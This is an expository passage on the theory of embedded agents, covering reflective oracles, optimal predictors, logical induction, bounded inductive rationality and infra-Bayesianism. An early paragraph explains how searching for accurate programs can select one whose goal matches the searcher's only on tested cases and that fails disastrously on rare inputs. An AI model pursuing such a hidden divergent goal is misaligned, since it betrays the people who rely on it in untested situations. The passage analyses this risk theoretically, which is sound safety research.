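Demski and Garrabrant trace much of this problem to search. Someone who can't solve a task directly may search a large space of programs for one that performs well. The program they find may itself pursue a goal that matches the searcher's only in the cases tested.

Neither framework addresses the risk that a search for accurate programs will select one that gives disastrous answers to rare questions. One of Kosoy and Appel's constructions, a predictor for problems with sample answers, performs such a search. It tests every short program on the samples and runs the one with the lowest squared error. Suppose a program matches the best available except on one question in a million, where its answer is disastrous. If answers lie between 0 and 1, its average squared error is at most a millionth higher. The predictor can use such programs and remain optimal,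 as long as the share of disastrous answers shrinks fast enough as the questions grow.

No practical test can rule out a late failure from only a program's length and its record so far, because among programs of length $L$ that print 1 for a while and eventually print 0, the longest delay before the first 0 grows faster than any computable function of $L$.

| Problem | Reflective oracles | Optimal predictors | Still missing |
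|---|---|---|---|
| Decision theory | Exact comparison of actions among agents that predict one another | The same within a budget, with stable "what if" estimates when the agent can't foresee its choice | A source for counterfactuals; policies that take unobserved cases into account |
| World models | Hypotheses that include the agent and its equals | Best estimates of facts too costly to compute | Several levels of description; finding the agent within its world |
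| Trust in successors | Almost nothing, since the agent already knows what follows from its beliefs | Estimates of how often a stronger program succeeds | Safe self-modification; specifying the goal |
| Conflict among parts | Nothing | Nothing, and one construction relies on the risky kind of search | A safe way to search for programs |

### The objection from logical omniscience

The main objection to reflective oracles as a model of embedded agents has two premises and a conclusion:

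1. An agent with a reflective oracle knows every consequence of its beliefs.
2. A real embedded agent is smaller than its world, so it can't know every consequence of its beliefs.
3. Therefore the oracle removes the problem of self-reference but not the problem of being small.

The first premise is slightly too strong. With one query, the agent can find out whether White can force a win in chess, because some program would eventually settle it. But a program that searches for an odd perfect number may run forever, and then the oracle may give either answer. So the agent knows whatever a program could work out in a finite time, however long. No physical agent comes close to knowing that much, so the weaker premise is enough for the objection.

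The second premise covers two limits. An agent may have too little memory to store a correct description of its world, or the description may be short but the agent may lack the time to work out what it implies. As Demski and Garrabrant point out, an agent could know the true laws of physics and the initial conditions and still predict events only very roughly.

The conclusion follows, but it is an objection only if a model of embedded agency has to deal with everything at once. Demski and Garrabrant imagine a programmer who complains that a theorist's abstract model would be far too slow to run. The theorist replies that nobody intends to run it, because it is meant to explain something that also happens in systems one could run. The similar reply here is that an ideal model separates the effects of being embedded from the effects of having limited resources. The two players in Matching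 Pennies get stuck even with unlimited time, so limited time can't be the cause.

This reply is convincing for self-reference because optimal predictors support it. Kosoy removed the unlimited computing power and could still resolve the contradiction in much the same way, with a fixed-point theorem and estimates that fall at random on either side of a threshold. Something in the ideal model therefore carries over to bounded agents.

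The reply works much less well for problems that exist only because resources are limited. The problem of trusting a smarter successor disappears in the ideal model, so we can't use the model to work out what such trust should look like. The two factors also interact. If neither of two bounded players can compute the bit that decides who wins, they can be in equilibrium when both always show heads, but players who knew the bit would have to randomise. Solving the ideal game and then adding a small error would not give that result.

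Demski and Garrabrant concede that whatever makes a model intractable sometimes also makes it too unlike the thing it is meant to explain. The earlier paper *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* similarly expresses the belief, "albeit unproven", that simple designs that would act perfectly given enough time may be bad starting points for agents that do their best with the time they have.

### Logical induction

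*Logical induction*, mentioned earlier in the version with a time-limited oracle, never assumes omniscience. A reasoner can't adequately handle logical uncertainty by starting from a prior over mathematical statements and updating on each new proof, because no computable prior is consistent with all the consequences of a sufficiently rich theory. According to Demski and Garrabrant, updating such a prior on more and more theorems makes its probabilities swing wildly instead of settling down.

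*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016) replaces the prior with a market. On each day $n$, the market sets a price $\mathbb{P}_n(\phi)$ between 0 and 1 for every sentence $\phi$, and a share in $\phi$ is worth 1 if $\phi$ is true and 0 if it is false. A *deductive process* publishes more and more proven sentences. The prices satisfy the *logical induction criterion* if no efficiently computable trader can exploit them, that is, make unlimited gains while risking only a limited loss. The reasoner uses these prices as its probabilities.

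The classical argument for obeying the laws of probability is that anyone who breaks them will accept a set of bets that is sure to lose. A reasoner who doesn't know all the consequences of its beliefs can't avoid every such set of bets. The logical induction criterion requires only that traders with limited computing time can't exploit the reasoner.

The market can also price sentences about its own prices. For each day $n$, let $\chi_n$ be the sentence "on day $n$, the price of $\chi_n$ is below 0.8". If the price is 0.7, the sentence is true, so a trader who buys a share gains 0.3. If the price is 0.9, the sentence is false, so a trader who sells a share gains 0.9. If the price differed from 0.8 by at least some fixed amount on infinitely many days, a trader could repeat one of these trades and gain without limit. The prices must therefore converge to 0.8.

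Each day, the price is either below 0.8 or not, so $\chi_n$ is either true or false. Traders can't profit much from this because the definition requires their orders to vary continuously with the prices. A trader who buys a full share at 0.7999999 and sells a full share at 0.8000001 must also place intermediate orders at the prices between them. A reflective oracle handles the liar by answering randomly, whereas the market sets a definite price so close to the threshold that no permitted trader can exploit which side it is on.

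*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter presentation of logical induction, states that a computable sequence of prices meeting the logical induction criterion exists for every deductive process, and calls the method a partial solution. The guarantees hold only in the limit, so prices can be absurd for the first billion days. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) also objects that the theory gives no upper bound on what a bounded reasoner can do and no useful estimate of how much computation it needs for a given task.

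Still, the market can learn to price true sentences near 1 before their proofs appear. Suppose a simple rule generates an endless list of true sentences, one per day, and the proof of each appears only years later. A trader can buy each sentence on its day if the price is low, and limit its risk by waiting for earlier purchases to pay off before buying more. To avoid being exploited, the market has to learn to price these sentences near 1 on the day they come up.

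An optimal predictor's squared error, averaged over a distribution of questions, is nearly as low as any efficient program can achieve, though that may still be large. The predictor may fail on every question in some simple family if the family becomes rare enough in the distribution. A logical inductor can't fail forever on such a family, but it may fail on any finite part of it. A logical inductor also assigns a probability to a single conjecture, which the theory of optimal predictors doesn't. An optimal predictor has the advantage of answering in polynomial time, though for many problems it needs advice that no known method can supply.

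### Bounded inductive rationality

Logical induction concerns beliefs, and an agent that uses those beliefs to choose still has to estimate what would have happened if it had acted differently. In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) apply a similar idea directly to choices. They object to logical omniscience because it is unrealistic and because it creates contradictions when the environment can contain a description of the agent.

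In this model, an agent faces an endless series of decisions. A hypothesis specifies an option for each decision and predicts the reward. Roughly, the agent is rational if it tests each efficiently computable hypothesis infinitely often and follows the ones that reliably lead to the high rewards they predict.

In a repeated five-and-ten problem, suppose the agent has settled on the five because it believes that taking the ten pays nothing. One simple hypothesis recommends taking the ten and predicts a payoff of 10 dollars. The agent has to test this hypothesis, receives 10 dollars when it does, and must follow the hypothesis after enough successful tests. The agent never has to reason about what *would* happen if it did something it knows it won't do. The tests can also be rare. If the agent tests a hypothesis in rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, it makes only 20 tests in the first million rounds.

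The approach shares two weaknesses with other methods that rely on exploration. First, testing a harmful action even once can cause permanent damage. Second, the result of testing an action may differ from the result of taking it as a policy. Demski and Garrabrant describe someone applying for a job as a security guard, whose interviewer can read their source code. The interviewer might overlook a theft that happens only as a rare random experiment, but would never hire someone who steals as a policy. An agent that learned from its experiments would conclude that stealing is a good policy.

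For games, Oesterheld and colleagues prove a *folk theorem* about which strategies such agents can converge to. Folk theorems typically allow any outcome that gives every player more than it could secure on its own. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs from 0 to 3, a player can secure 1 by defecting, so such a theorem would allow mutual cooperation, which gives each player 2, along with many other outcomes. Something outside the theory of the individual agent determines which outcome occurs, as it does when reflective oracles have several consistent answers.

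### Hypotheses that describe only part of the world

Most of the learning theorems for agents with reflective oracles require a grain of truth. Meulemans and colleagues expect any practical approximation of their own agents to lack one, and they leave open whether performance would then decline gradually.

Suppose a coin is fair, but a Bayesian learner considers only two hypotheses, that it lands heads one third of the time or two thirds of the time, and starts by giving them equal odds. Each head doubles the odds of the second hypothesis, and each tail halves them. The learner is more than 99 per cent sure of the second hypothesis whenever heads are seven ahead, and equally sure of the first whenever tails are seven ahead. With a fair coin, both happen infinitely often, so the learner keeps switching between two confident but false beliefs.

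Kosoy and Appel's infra-Bayesianism avoids this by letting a hypothesis be a *credal set*, a convex set of probability distributions, instead of a single distribution. The agent picks the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward over that set. The true world still has to fit one of the hypotheses, but that hypothesis need not describe it completely. This suits a small agent, because an incomplete description can be much shorter than a complete one.

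In the earlier example, every even-numbered bit repeats the bit before it, and an adversary chooses the rest in some uncomputable way. No computable distribution describes this world, but the set of all distributions that obey the rule on even bits contains it. If the agent may bet one unit at even odds on each bit, or decline, it always wins on even bits by betting on a repeat. No bet on an odd bit has a positive expected value in the worst case, so the agent can decline those. It then earns half a unit per bit on average, whatever the adversary does.

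In that example, the agent knows the rule. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) studies how an agent could learn one, using a *multi-armed bandit*, a set of slot machines with unknown payouts. Each machine's payouts normally follow a fixed probability distribution, which Kosoy replaces with a credal set. In the worst case, a machine that pays 1 with a fixed probability of 0.5 is better than one whose probability of paying 1 may vary between 0.4 and 0.6. The agent's *regret* is how far its total reward falls short of what the best worst-case choice guarantees.

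Kosoy proves upper bounds on regret, and lower bounds showing that the main quantities in the upper bounds are in some sense necessary. In one special case, the upper bound over $N$ rounds is of order $D^2\sqrt{N}$, where $D$ is the dimension of the problem, while earlier work achieves $D\sqrt{N}$. With $D = 10$ and a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, Kosoy's bound is 0.1 per round and the earlier one is 0.01. The paper leaves open when such algorithms can run efficiently and how to extend the results from bandits to reinforcement learning, where actions also change the agent's situation.

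Later work has taken up both the theory and these open questions. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) continues the study of regret, and Kosoy's *Ambiguous online learning* appeared in the proceedings of the 2026 Conference on Learning Theory. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) makes the claim stated in its title. Infra-Bayesian agents maximise worst-case reward, so one would expect them to do well on that measure, and success on it doesn't show how much average reward they give up. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (October 2026) addresses how much computation is needed. This matters for embedded agents because an incomplete hypothesis reduces what the agent has to know about its world, but finding the best policy for the worst case may still take too much computation.

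A grain of truth gives an agent accurate predictions in the long run and, among agents that share an oracle, a way to reach equilibrium. A credal set gives it a minimum reward even if it never learns to predict the rest of the world. In one coordination game, for example, two agents get 1 each if both choose action 1, 1/2 each if both choose action 0, and nothing otherwise. Agents with a shared oracle may get 1 each. The most that an agent whose only hypothesis is that the other might do anything can guarantee itself is an expected payoff of 1/3, by choosing action 1 with probability 1/3. If it learns that the other agent chooses action 1 at least 80 per cent of the time, it can guarantee itself an expected payoff of at least 0.8 by always choosing action 1.
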